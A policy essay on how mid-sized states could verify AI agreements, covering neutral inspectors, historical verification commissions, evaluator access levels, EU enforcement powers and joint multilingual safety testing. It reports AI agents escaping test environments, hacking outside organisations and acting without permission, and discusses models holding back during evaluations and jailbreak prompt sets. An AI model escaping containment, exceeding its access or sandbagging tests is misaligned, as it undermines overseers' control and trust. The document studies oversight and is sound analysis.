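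States have good reason to fear retaliation. China froze political relations with Norway for six years after the Norwegian Nobel Committee gave the 2010 Peace Prize to Liu Xiaobo, a Chinese dissident, although the Norwegian government does not control the committee. In 2020 the Australian government called for an independent inquiry into the origins of COVID-19, and within months China had put heavy duties on Australian barley and wine, officially because of dumping. Governments can spread this risk by issuing findings jointly so that no single country is the accuser, which works better with fifteen countries than with three.

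Lack of skill may be the easiest objection to overcome, at least for simple checks. Counting chips or comparing a model's fingerprints doesn't require the ability to build a frontier model. Australia already has an office for nuclear and chemical verification, and the Lowy Institute proposes that this office plan the research jointly with the country's AI Safety Institute. Testing whether a model is hiding a dangerous ability is much harder, and frontier labs compete for the people who can do it. The AI Safety Institute has A$29.9 million over four years and relies on cooperation from companies. Anthropic has agreed to joint safety evaluations with it in a memorandum of understanding, which is useful but leaves the institute partly reliant on a company it might have to criticise.

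### Six candidates

Switzerland comes closest to political neutrality, since it belongs to no military alliance. But other states can stop recognizing its neutrality. After Switzerland adopted the EU's sanctions on Russia in 2022, the Russian government declared that it was no longer neutral and refused to let it represent Ukraine's interests in Moscow. If Switzerland joined American chip controls, China could respond the same way.

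Singapore has close defence ties with the United States, trades heavily with China, and has long worked to stay on good terms with both. Like Australia, it was a founding member of the Network, so it has some evaluation skill. But its sovereign wealth fund GIC has invested in Anthropic. Norway's oil fund owns shares in Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet, so a finding that halted a large American training run could cost future Norwegian pensioners money. Norway also helped to launch the Call, which might make it look like a campaigner for tighter limits. These interests could bias a checker in opposite directions, and a suspicious government could cite whichever suited it.

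The United Arab Emirates has a larger stake. Abu Dhabi's investment company MGX has put money into OpenAI. If the Emirates also supplied inspectors for a compute cap, those inspectors would be checking the American tenants of their own country's data centres. Inspectors from other countries should inspect those sites instead.

Kazakhstan has ties to rival powers. It belongs to a Russian-led military alliance, borders China, and has joined both Pax Silica and the Call. It isn't neutral in the way Switzerland is, and its two powerful neighbours, Russia and China, can put pressure on it. Even so, a Kazakh member could make a team that included an Australian more acceptable to Beijing.

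If the two rivals insisted on a single outside checker, Switzerland or Singapore would be the most likely choice of the six. Australia and Norway make more sense as members of a mixed team.

### Could a country build a frontier model and still check others?

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes that mid-sized economies, which it calls bridge powers, become frontier developers themselves by pooling chips, researchers and data to build a competitive model. They would start far behind. By the Blueprint's figures, the six G7 countries other than the United States together have about 7% as much compute as the United States and a third as much as China. According to the Paris Peace Forum's summary, the alternatives are depending on foreign systems, which risks coercion, or falling behind.

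Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey support the idea and add that it may be technically possible because new methods let data centres in different countries share one training run. Nobody has yet demonstrated the newest methods at the scale of the largest models. Leicht, a self-described critic of such projects, admits in *The Moonshot* that the evidence increasingly supports the worst case, in which frontier AI is essential and the United States is too volatile to rely on.

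A member of such a partnership would lose much of the standing that the Lowy argument attributes to it, because it would have a lab to favour and a programme that could use a rival's secrets. The problem would probably be worst in the early years, when the shared model was behind and its builders had most to gain from seeing OpenAI's methods. If the project succeeded, its members would jointly control a frontier lab and would need inspecting themselves.

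The Oxford Martin School's summary of the Blueprint calls for bridge powers to "track or even surpass" the frontier and also to act as "trusted brokers". In context, the brokers are suppliers of reliable AI to industry, and a state with its own lab can fill that role. Having a lab is much less compatible with refereeing an agreement between the United States and China.

Members of the partnership would gain some of the knowledge and practice that a checker needs. Their engineers would learn how large training runs work and where an operator might hide one. The partnership could also open its own data centres to inspection first, to test the procedures on a lab whose owners want the procedures to work. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey hope that the partnership would favour safety, but they say it would not do so by default.

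One solution is to divide the work. France and Germany might build a model together while Switzerland and Singapore stayed out and inspected. Partial members would be harder to classify. Sweden might contribute only electricity and some researchers, but it would have a stake in the model's success if it received guaranteed access in return. A sensible rule would bar partnership members from inspecting competing labs but let them serve as trainers or technical advisers.

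### The neutral commission in Korea

The Korean armistice of July 1953 tested several of these ideas at once. It allowed each side to replace its troops and weapons but not to add to them. The negotiators assigned the job of checking this to a Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission, whose history Jonsson (2006) tells in *The Foundation of the MAC and the NNSC*.

The armistice defined neutral nations as those whose combat forces had not fought in Korea. The American-led United Nations Command nominated Sweden and Switzerland, and the North Korean and Chinese commanders nominated Poland and Czechoslovakia, both Soviet allies. The Commission was therefore balanced, at least on paper, but had no fifth member to break ties. A separate commission on repatriating prisoners had the same four members plus India as chair, according to Charles University's *Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission and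 Repatriation Commission*.

The supervisory commission had twenty inspection teams, with two officers from each pair of countries on every team. Ten teams, five in the North and five in the South, worked at the only ports, airports and railway stations where troops and weapons could lawfully enter. The other ten were mobile and waited for reports of violations.

In North Korea, the inspectors had to announce their checks two hours ahead and could not see original documents. Everything they inspected matched the North's declarations exactly. Sven Grafström, the head of the Swedish delegation, thought effective control would need about a hundred inspection sites on each side instead of five.

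In an early case, in October 1953, the UN Command asked for a mobile team to visit Uiju airfield because it had intelligence that North Korea had smuggled in fighter aircraft in containers since the armistice. The Polish and Czechoslovak members first refused to send a team and then delayed it. The inspectors found no such containers when they arrived. The Swiss member asked for the airfield's log to establish whether the fighters there had arrived before or after the armistice, but the base commander refused. The Czechoslovaks then proposed reporting that the aircraft had been there during the war. The Swedes and Swiss would not sign, and the Commission sent no report.

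The American magazine Time reported in 1956 that the inspectors had moved freely around South Korea while communist members obstructed them in the North. Jonsson's account describes restrictions in the South as well. From April 1954 the UN Command also withheld original documents and allowed some inspections only on application. Both sides broke the armistice's rules in the demilitarised zone, and the Americans accused the Polish and Czechoslovak delegations of spying in the South. Poland and Czechoslovakia had little of their own to gain in Korea, but each had an ally that did. China would see a similar risk that Australian inspectors might leak information to an ally.

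By 1955 the UN Command wanted to abolish the Commission and modernise its forces. Sweden and Switzerland agreed that the inspections were pointless, but they refused to withdraw on American terms, partly because they feared damaging their relations with China and the Soviet Union. On 31 May 1956 the UN Command announced that it was suspending inspections in the South. It complained of northern violations and of obstruction by the Polish and Czechoslovak members. It also said that the North had filed only 162 reports on weapons, none mentioning aircraft, while the UN Command had filed 1,969. The Commission withdrew all its teams in June. Jonsson notes that the suspension itself broke the armistice, which required both sides to agree to any change. A year later the UN Command also dropped the ban on new weapons.

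Even a Commission of four Swiss delegations would have failed for lack of access, because it could not have made the base commander hand over his log. The even split caused a separate problem by preventing the Commission from reporting that he had refused. A commission on AI could avoid this by having an odd number of members or letting any member file a separate report. The Korean Commission's presence did have some value. Switzerland and Sweden still have officers at Panmunjom, and Jonsson credits the reduced Commission with helping to keep the peace.

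### The six leaders' offer of 1986

Thirty years after the teams left the Korean ports, six political leaders from Argentina, Greece, India, Mexico, Sweden and Tanzania offered to verify a halt to nuclear testing. None of these countries had a nuclear arsenal, though India had exploded a device in 1974. Greece was in NATO and India had a friendship treaty with the Soviet Union, so this group also had some balance between the two blocs.

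The Soviet Union had stopped testing in August 1985 and wanted the United States to join it. On 7 August 1986, at Ixtapa in Mexico, the six leaders published a detailed plan, which the United Nations circulated as *Carta de fecha 14 de agosto de 1986 dirigida al Secretario General* (1986). It offered:

- five to eight temporary seismic stations around each of the test sites in Nevada, Semipalatinsk and Novaya Zemlya, for an initial year
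- observers at 20 to 30 existing earthquake stations in each country, to confirm that staff ran the instruments properly and reported all the data
- inspections when a shallow earthquake might look like a nuclear test, and inspections of large chemical explosions

All eight countries would have the data from the test sites. Alfonsín, Papandreu and colleagues (1986) also proposed, in a letter to Reagan titled *Mensaje de los Jefes de Estado y de Gobierno*, that their experts meet with those of the two superpowers.

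The Soviet government welcomed the idea but did not need it. Mikhail Gorbachev had answered an earlier message from the group in November 1985, and the Soviet ambassador sent his reply to the UN as *Letter dated 12 November 1985 from the Permanent Representative* (Troyanovsky, 1985). Gorbachev wrote that the superpowers' own equipment could easily detect explosions, but that a total ban could also make use of the group's suggestions. He urged Reagan to accept an earlier version of the offer, which involved monitoring devices on the six countries' own territories, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Offer to Open Test Sites*. Eleven days after the Ixtapa meeting, he extended the Soviet halt to testing to the end of the year. American government analysts noted in FBIS Trends (1986) that he cited the six leaders' appeals, apparently to show international support.

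Reagan declined to halt testing, but he raised no objection to Swedish or Mexican monitors. In a written answer to the Mexican newspaper *Excélsior*, published by the Reagan Library (1986), he said that a moratorium was not in American security interests and that reliance on nuclear deterrence made testing "imperative". *Gorbachev Extends Nuclear Test Moratorium Till Jan. 1* (Los Angeles Times, 1986) reports that American officials had also cited the difficulty of verifying compliance. The six leaders had addressed that difficulty in some detail, but this made no difference while Reagan wanted to keep testing.

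The superpowers were also finding ways to deal with each other directly. Reagan had invited Soviet experts to measure an American test in Nevada, according to a White House statement in the Reagan Library (1985). In July 1986 the Soviet leadership approved joint research by American and Soviet scientists in the resolution *On building seismic stations* (1986).

The parallel with AI is awkward for the signatories of the Call because the American government has so far kept pre-release access voluntary, and better inspectors won't change that if its real objection is to limits on American labs. A detailed offer could still help if Washington and Beijing agreed on a limit but not on who should check it.

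### An inspector whose ally has cheated

Suppose the United States and China agree to cap training runs at 10²⁷ operations, and an Australian leads an inspection of an American data centre with 400,000 chips. To show that no run reached the cap over 90 days, the operator must account for a little over 7 million chip-days of other work, but it can document only 5 million. It says the rest went to customers whose contracts forbid disclosure.

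The inspector can't prove that anyone cheated. She could reasonably report the gap or give the company another month to find its records. Australia has no frontier lab to protect, but it expects to receive American nuclear-powered submarines. If her government learns of the gap before China does, someone in Canberra will probably suggest the extra month. To be impartial, she would have to give the American company the same amount of time as she would give a Chinese one.

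The agreement could take most of this decision away from her. It could set a deadline for missing records and require a report once it passes. It could also send the measurements to all parties at the same moment, much as the six leaders proposed for their seismic data, so that no government can intervene first. The Polish and Czechoslovak members of the Korean commission were able to protect their ally because they could delay an inspection and then block the report.

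If she reports the gap, Beijing will have good reason to believe her, because the finding goes against her country's interests. It would have much less reason to believe an Australian report that the site was clean. Most inspections of an honest operator would end with a clean report, so for routine inspections of American data centres, China would want a second signature from a country that doesn't depend on the United States for its defence.

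## What evaluators are allowed to see, and who grants it

An inspector checking a compute cap under a treaty could at least demand the operator's records. Most evaluators today have to ask the developer for whatever they see, and the developer's answer limits what they can conclude. It helps to picture access as a ladder with five rungs:

1. The public interface. Testers send prompts to the model as any customer would, with the developer's safeguards in place.
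2. The interface without safeguards. Testers use a version that doesn't block dangerous requests.
3. Fine-tuning. Testers give the model further training on their own examples, which changes its weights.
4. The weights, on the developer's premises. Testers run the model on machines there and study its inner workings, but can't take a copy home.
5. Records and people. Testers read training records and logs of how the company uses the model internally, and they interview staff.

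Suppose evaluators in Kenya want to know whether a new model can break into a hospital's network. They ask it to try through the public interface, and it refuses. They now know that the safeguards stopped those prompts on that day, which is most of what they need to check a claim that a safeguard is switched on. But they still don't know whether the model could break into the network if someone bypassed the safeguards or stole the weights. They can't always repeat the developer's own tests either. Some headline results that Anthropic published for its June models depend on internal testing tools, large computing budgets or configurations that the public interface doesn't offer, according to *CAISS analysis of Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* from Simula, a Norwegian research laboratory.

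On the second rung, evaluators can measure the ability itself. The June models illustrate the difference because they are one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and is available only to a small number of trusted partners, according to Anthropic's system card, the report a developer publishes on a model's tests.

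If Mythos 5 gets into a simulated hospital network, evaluators know it is capable of doing so. Failures are harder to interpret, partly because it takes many of them to show that the success rate is low. After ten failures in ten independent attempts, evaluators can be 95% confident only that the true success rate is below about 26%. To bring that figure under 1%, they need about 300 failures in a row. Each attempt may take hours of computing, so the length of access can matter as much as the level of access.

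The model might also have failed because the prompts were poor or because it was holding back. Evaluators can check for both by fine-tuning the model on some solved examples and testing it again. A little training will often bring out an ability the model already had, but a few hundred examples are unlikely to teach it a difficult skill it lacked. The same exercise shows how easily someone with the weights could remove the safeguards.

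Evaluators with access to the weights can compute the model's fingerprint, which they need to support the claim that the model in use is the one they tested. They can also keep their questions secret. A developer can record every prompt sent through an interface, and a hidden test is much less useful once the developer has seen it. On the fourth rung, evaluators can insist on machines cut off from the developer's network. If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough computing power can reach the third and fourth rungs without asking, though only after the release.

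Only the fifth rung lets an outsider investigate past events. In September 2026 Anthropic published its own review of four incidents in which Claude models had reached the open internet during supposedly closed tests. Prompting the models would not reveal whether there was a fifth incident. Evaluators also need access to records or staff to check how much compute a training run used, what a company does with unreleased models, and whether it has disclosed the risks it knows about.

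### Who got Claude Mythos

The release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 showed how governments get access to frontier models. The model was so much more capable than its predecessors, particularly at finding and exploiting software flaws, that Anthropic decided against general release and offered it to selected partners for defensive work, in a programme called Project Glasswing. The partners were at first 12 American technology companies and about 40 other organisations, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*.

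Anthropic went to American officials first. It briefed the Commerce Department and the federal cybersecurity agency before it announced Claude Mythos Preview, and it gave the National Security Agency access, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree*. Britain's AI Security Institute also got the model and published its findings on 13 April. On tasks that no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded almost three quarters of the time, according to MLex's *Claude Mythos a 'step up' from previous AI models, UK regulator finds* (2026). It was also the first model to finish the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a network, which it did in three of ten attempts. With only ten attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%. The institute could not say whether the model would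 succeed against well-defended systems.

Other governments got much less access. Politico spoke to officials from eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe, and only Germany's BSI confirmed it was talking to Anthropic. The Decoder notes that those talks gave the BSI some insight into how the model worked but no chance to test it. Anthropic reportedly briefed Australian agencies without giving them the model, and Australian officials and financial regulators then warned local organisations to strengthen their defences, according to Information Age's *Anthropic gives Mythos AI to Australia's cyber defenders*.

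The governments left out mostly issued warnings and negotiated, while the European Commission examined whether EU law applied. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) reports that by early June the EU had said Anthropic was offering it access, and that OpenAI had decided to give the Commission its own restricted model, GPT-5.5-Cyber. In the longer term, the paper suggests, these governments could align with one superpower and offer its companies data, energy or favourable treatment in return for access, or they could coordinate with each other. It prefers coordination, partly because alignment doesn't guarantee access to the best models in a crisis.

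MLex's *Anthropic expands Mythos access to 150 new organizations in 15 countries* (2026) reports that on 2 June Anthropic extended Mythos Preview to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, provided that each met its security requirements. According to Information Age, Australia's signals intelligence agency welcomed the news, and the other countries reportedly included France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea. Much of this access was for securing software, and a power company that uses the model to find vulnerabilities in its own systems has no particular duty to tell its government what else the model can do.

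The American order of 12 June cut off foreign users of Fable 5 and the newer Mythos 5, and Anthropic withdrew both models from all users. DW reports that officials worried about misuse by military intelligence users in China, Russia and elsewhere. From then on, a foreign evaluator who wanted to see an American model had to consider whether the American government, as well as the company, would allow it.

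Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to the British institute, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. It was the first time the institute had not received a major model before launch. Comparable American organisations did have access. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, began testing Mythos 5 on 10 September after months of talks, but Anthropic had already replaced that model.

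| Model | Release in 2026 | Britain's AI Security Institute | ENISA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April, to selected partners | Published results on 13 April | Reportedly part of the June expansion |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June, to selected partners | Tested it; the system card includes results | Began testing on 10 September |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September, to selected partners | Did not get it before release | Still without it in mid-September |
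| GPT-6 Astra | Early September, to the public | Tested it before release | Had access by 10 September |

The explanation emerged later that month. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), citing Politico, reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British institute until the US government had tested them. A senior official said this was the policy for every new frontier model, and that it aimed to secure American systems before the models were shared with partners. If the policy did apply to every model, either American testers finished with GPT-6 Astra quickly or there were exceptions. The request reportedly also covered Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies launched on 22 September, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026).

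The administration dropped the request within weeks. American developers can again give the British institute early access without going against the White House's wishes, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times on 12 October. They are still not required to give it.

### Agreements with companies and with other institutes

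Australia had signed a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic on 1 April, about a week before the Mythos announcement, but at first it received only a briefing. In its announcement of the memorandum, Anthropic (2026) promised to take part in joint safety evaluations and to share findings on new capabilities and risks. The Lowy Institute describes the memorandum as committing the company to joint safety evaluations. The signed text (Australian Government, 2026) is weaker. It provides for "technical exchanges and collaborations" with Australia's AI Safety Institute, but doesn't mention evaluations or access to unreleased models. Most of it concerns productivity, energy, data centres and start-ups, and it ends by stating that it is "not intended to have legal effect". If Anthropic declined an evaluation, Australia could complain that the company had broken its public promise, but it would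 have no contract to enforce.

Anthropic says the Australian agreement is similar to its arrangements with the American, British and Japanese institutes, which it says have included early access. Yet Information Age reports that only the American and British governments had Mythos Preview before June. Such an arrangement evidently doesn't guarantee access to any particular model, and outside evaluators most need to see the models that a company is most nervous about.

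The second way to get access is through another country's institute. Australia signed a memorandum with Britain, announced by the Australian Government (2026) on 25 May, that covers joint research and sharing information on capabilities, risks and good testing practice. The Australian Government's *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada* has similar terms, including the exchange of methods, tools and evaluations. Such agreements help a new institute. British testers could explain how they built their 32-step simulation, and Australians could run it on any model they can access. But British testers probably can't share a model that a company has lent them, and they did not get Mythos 5.1 before its release themselves. After the Mythos 5.1 report, Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British policy organisation, described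 as "unserious" any British AI strategy that relies on the country's testing institute beyond the next two years.

### What the EU can demand

The European Union relies on law. The AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, sets out the main powers by article:

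- Article 91: the Commission can require documents and information.
- Article 92: it can evaluate a model itself or have others do so, and can require access to it.
- Article 93: it can order a company to meet its duties or reduce a risk, and can restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU.
- Article 101: it can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

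For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum fine is €1.5 billion. The Commission can also fine a company for giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model, even if the model turns out to be harmless.

These powers reach well up the ladder. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that access under Article 92 can include source code. Article 91 covers at least some of the records on the fifth rung. The Commission's summary of its powers does not mention interviews inside a lab. The AI Office has a secure channel for whistleblowers, described in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), but it relies on an employee coming forward. Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside frontier labs, which would fill much of this gap if the companies let them in.

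So far the Office has mostly asked questions. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical discussions with companies as the Office's "first tool of choice", with formal powers kept for cases where discussions aren't enough. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. More than 30 companies received them, and Cornelißen notes that most had not yet had informal contact with the Office.

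In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President for technology, disclosed requests to OpenAI and Anthropic that followed two incidents over the summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The Office had judged the companies' voluntary documents insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarised reporting by Euronews. On 24 November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) still highlighted the Commission's questions among its topics. The Office has apparently not yet fined a company or forced one to hand over a model under Article 92.

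The threat of mandatory access may already have helped. According to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, Virkkunen had pointed out in advance that access to models would become mandatory where necessary once the powers applied. ENISA began testing Mythos 5 less than six weeks after the powers took effect. But Anthropic had offered ENISA access before then, and the American restrictions could also explain the delay, so the timing is weak evidence that the threat helped.

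### How far market access goes

The EU's powers depend on a company wanting to sell there, which is a weakness with a model like Mythos Preview. Laura Caroli, who helped draft the Act, told Politico that the EU was on the sidelines because Anthropic had not put the model on the market. The Decoder adds that EU guidelines sometimes treat a company's internal use of a model as placing it on the market, for example if that use is essential to a service it provides in the EU. There is similar doubt about the October requests. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) points out that it is unclear whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. The law is therefore least certain before release, when an evaluator's findings could do the most good.

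A company's home government can also give it orders that conflict with a foreign regulator's. If the AI Office had demanded access to Mythos 5 for its testers in mid-June, Anthropic could not have complied without violating the American order. It would very probably have obeyed the US government and, if pressed, kept the model out of Europe. That would have reduced the company's revenue, but it would also have deprived European hospitals and banks of a tool for finding security vulnerabilities in their systems.

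The EU has a right to access models but too few people to test them. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). In *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*, Virkkunen announced that the EU aims to expand its evaluation capacity by 2027, especially for cybersecurity. Britain's institute has more than 100 technical staff, can pay above the usual government rates, and had tested at least 16 models by April. Its testers are better, but it has no right to access models. If the politics allowed it, British staff could carry out evaluations for the AI Office, which would suit both sides.

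*How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that companies decide for themselves what "safe" means, which evaluation counts as conclusive and when to stop testing, and that nobody requires them to disclose these as decisions. Even a good evaluator with full access may therefore confirm every number in a system card without learning that the company stopped testing a week early. The paper proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them.

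Small countries would probably struggle to use their markets the same way, because they have little revenue to withhold. Whatever the size of the country, a company that gives evaluators access has to assign engineers to help them and take some risk that its secrets will leak, and much of that work and risk stays the same. Companies might accept this for India or Japan, or for a group of smaller countries that set one condition together.

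Smaller countries might do better to ask the EU to share its findings. Once a company has opened a model to the AI Office, letting South Korea, for example, read the results adds little to the company's burden. Confidentiality rules would limit what the Office could pass on, so the countries would have to negotiate with both the companies and the EU.

### Does voluntary access make evaluators dependent?

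After the Mythos 5.1 report, the campaigner Ed Newton-Rex wrote that an institute relying on labs to volunteer their models "has no teeth", and argued that governments should make independent testing mandatory. Even a company that doesn't refuse outright can choose the version, the dates and the level of access. An institute that hopes to see the company's next model also has a reason to phrase its criticism of the current one gently, even if nobody asks it to.

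The British institute doesn't seem to be captured by the companies it evaluates. During tests in August it found that agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic had acted without permission, and The Next Web calls it one of the most direct critics of how such agents behave. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute a few weeks later. The White House's policy is a better explanation for this than punishment, and OpenAI still submitted GPT-6 Astra. Worryingly, Anthropic seems to have faced few consequences for refusing. The British government did not criticise the company, and a spokesperson said only that the institute was still working closely with its partners, "including Anthropic".

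Companies have reasons to want outside tests. Anthropic says that early access for government institutes has helped developers make their models safer. This is plausible, since a tester who finds a way round a safeguard before release saves the company from learning about it afterwards. A bank choosing a model will also trust a government institute's findings more than the seller's. The Next Web points out that one withheld model may be an exception, because the British institute had tested both Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra.

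But a company that wants credible tests can choose who does them. Anthropic reported in its system card that METR, an American non-profit, had tested Mythos 5.1. METR's work may be just as rigorous as the British institute's, but METR doesn't answer to any government outside the United States. Companies are probably also less interested in being tested higher up the ladder. Results from the first two rungs help them fix a product, while logs and interviews can turn up evidence for a lawsuit. In the Paris Declaration, developers promise to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which lets them stop where they like.

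Voluntary testing is still useful, because the British institute learned more about Mythos Preview in April by invitation than the EU did with a law that the Commission could not yet enforce. Without any new powers, institutes could make it harder for companies to refuse them access by publishing, for each major release, which rungs of access the company offered, for how many days, and whether it restricted what they could report. Henry de Zoete, the British institute's director, has already acknowledged publicly that it did not get Mythos 5.1. If several institutes routinely published these details in the same format, a company that turned one of them away would have to explain itself to customers in all their countries.

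## Joint testing by national safety institutes

Publishing results in a common format helps only if the results are comparable. Two institutes' results are comparable if both test the same model and either get the same answer, apart from random error, or can explain why their answers differ. For example, if one institute shows the model some worked examples first and another gives it only the question, their scores may differ and both be right, because they measure performance under different conditions.

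An agreement that many states verify needs comparable test results. Suppose developers must hold back a model that scores above 80% on a hacking test, and an institute in Seoul measures 83% while one in Washington measures 77%. If nobody can explain the gap, the developer will cite the lower figure and each government will believe the institute it already trusted. A government that disliked a result could also order new tests with different settings until it got the one it wanted. States therefore have to agree on how to test before anyone knows the score.

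The institutes also have to make sure they are testing the same model. Companies that rent out access sometimes run a model at reduced numerical precision to save money, so two evaluators using different providers may be testing models that share a name but behave differently. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the Network, which now abbreviates its name as NAAIMES, warns evaluators about this.

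### The Network and its members

The Network, then called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The United States is the only frontier state among them, and China is not a member.

In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members dropped "safety" from the name and Britain became the Network's coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. A better explanation may be that the American government had removed the same word from the name of its own institute, CAISI, six months earlier. CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting. Two months later,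 in a statement about the Network, CAISI (2026) said that it would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests". The other members presumably pursue their own interests too, but those don't include looking after the leading American labs.

The members differ widely in resources and legal powers. Britain's institute has a strong testing staff but weak legal powers, while the reverse is true of the EU's AI Office. In 2024, the Canadian government budgeted C$50 million over five years for its institute, more than Australia's institute has. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, sets safety duties for developers of very large models, but a ministry enforces it rather than the country's institute.

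A country can take part without having an institute. Australia announced its institute in November 2025, after all three of the Network's joint exercises. For the second exercise, it drew on researchers at five organisations, including the national science agency's Data61 and the University of New South Wales, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

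### The pilot: one model, three sets of scores

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first exercise in October and November 2024. They chose to test Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights Meta had published, so they didn't need anyone's permission. They used public tests they knew were too easy to reveal much about the model, because they mainly wanted to see whether they could run a test together.

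On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the Singaporean team at first got 89.9%, the British 94.8% and the American 96.4%. All three had shown the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the Singaporeans and Americans had used the same eight. The teams shared their code and logs and went through the transcripts together. They traced the gap to the limit on the length of the model's answers and the way each team's software picked the final answer out of the text (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). After corrections, the Singaporean score rose to 96.2%.

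That left a gap of 1.6 points between the British and American scores. The teams gave margins of 0.6 and 0.5 points. If those are standard errors, the gap is about twice its own standard error, so chance could just about explain it. The British team's different worked examples could also explain it.

The second test, SQuAD2.0, measures reading comprehension. It includes questions that the passage doesn't answer, to see whether the model makes something up.

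| Institute | How it prompted the model | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Basic instructions, no examples | 73.3 |
| Singapore | Basic instructions, four examples | 77.5 |
| United States | Detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning, no examples | 82.7 |

The American team deliberately spent longer on its prompt and scored almost ten points higher than the British team. This time there was no bug to fix. If the threshold had been 80, the model would have crossed it only in the American team's test.

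Which score is better depends on the purpose of the test. An evaluator should use an ordinary prompt to learn what ordinary users will experience, but should try hard to bring out a dangerous ability when looking for one, because an attacker will. An institute with little staff time may therefore underestimate how dangerous models are, even without bias or bad faith. A rule based on test scores would have to set a minimum testing effort as well as a maximum score.

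Only the American team ran the third test, which covered 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the team had written its worked examples in English even when it tested other languages, and the members concluded that native speakers could help make the comparison fairer.

### Ten languages

Singapore led the second exercise, which involved native speakers and carried out its testing in the months up to February 2025. Participants came from every member except the United States. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes tested two models with published weights, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2.

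The full set had 699 prompts in five categories: 251 attempts to talk the model out of its instructions (jailbreaking), 148 prompts about privacy, and 100 each about intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. The institutes translated the prompts from English into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu, producing more than 6,000 translations, though some languages got only part of the set. The Singaporean team ran both models in all ten languages. A third AI model graded the replies, then people at the institutes graded them too, and the human grade counted where the two differed.

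On average, 85.1% of one model's replies and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. The institutes did not disclose which model was which. Results in the other languages were mostly a little worse than in English, and all were within about 10 to 15 points of it. The models did worst on jailbreaking prompts. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one model handled only about half of these acceptably. On privacy, though, the models did worse in English. One scored about 8 points lower in English than in its best other language, and the other about 14 points lower.

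The automated grader was less reliable than these averages might suggest. It disagreed with the human graders on 18.9% of the Japanese replies, 15.0% of the Telugu and 10.6% of the Mandarin. In the Japanese team's breakdown of 400 replies from one model, human graders judged 81 unacceptable. The automated grader caught 41 of those, passed the other 40 and raised no false alarms. An institute that had relied on it would have reported a failure rate of about 10% when the real rate was about 20%.

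The grader's most common mistake was to accept a reply that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful help anyway. It also tended to miss a refusal that wasn't in the first sentence, and refusals in Farsi often begin with an explanation. It passed a request for a ballad about "Caleb", who defends his town with illegal ammunition, but failed the Farsi version, in which the hero had an Afghan name.

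People brought knowledge that the automated grader lacked. One prompt asked for help in misusing T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but the Canadian team pointed out that the poem's copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so the request was harmless there. Singapore's Malay graders noticed that a prompt about forging someone's handwriting had become one about copying it, which sounds much more innocent. The automated grader rated as acceptable a Farsi response in which the model refused to reveal defence secrets but then recommended sending such information through messaging apps like Telegram.

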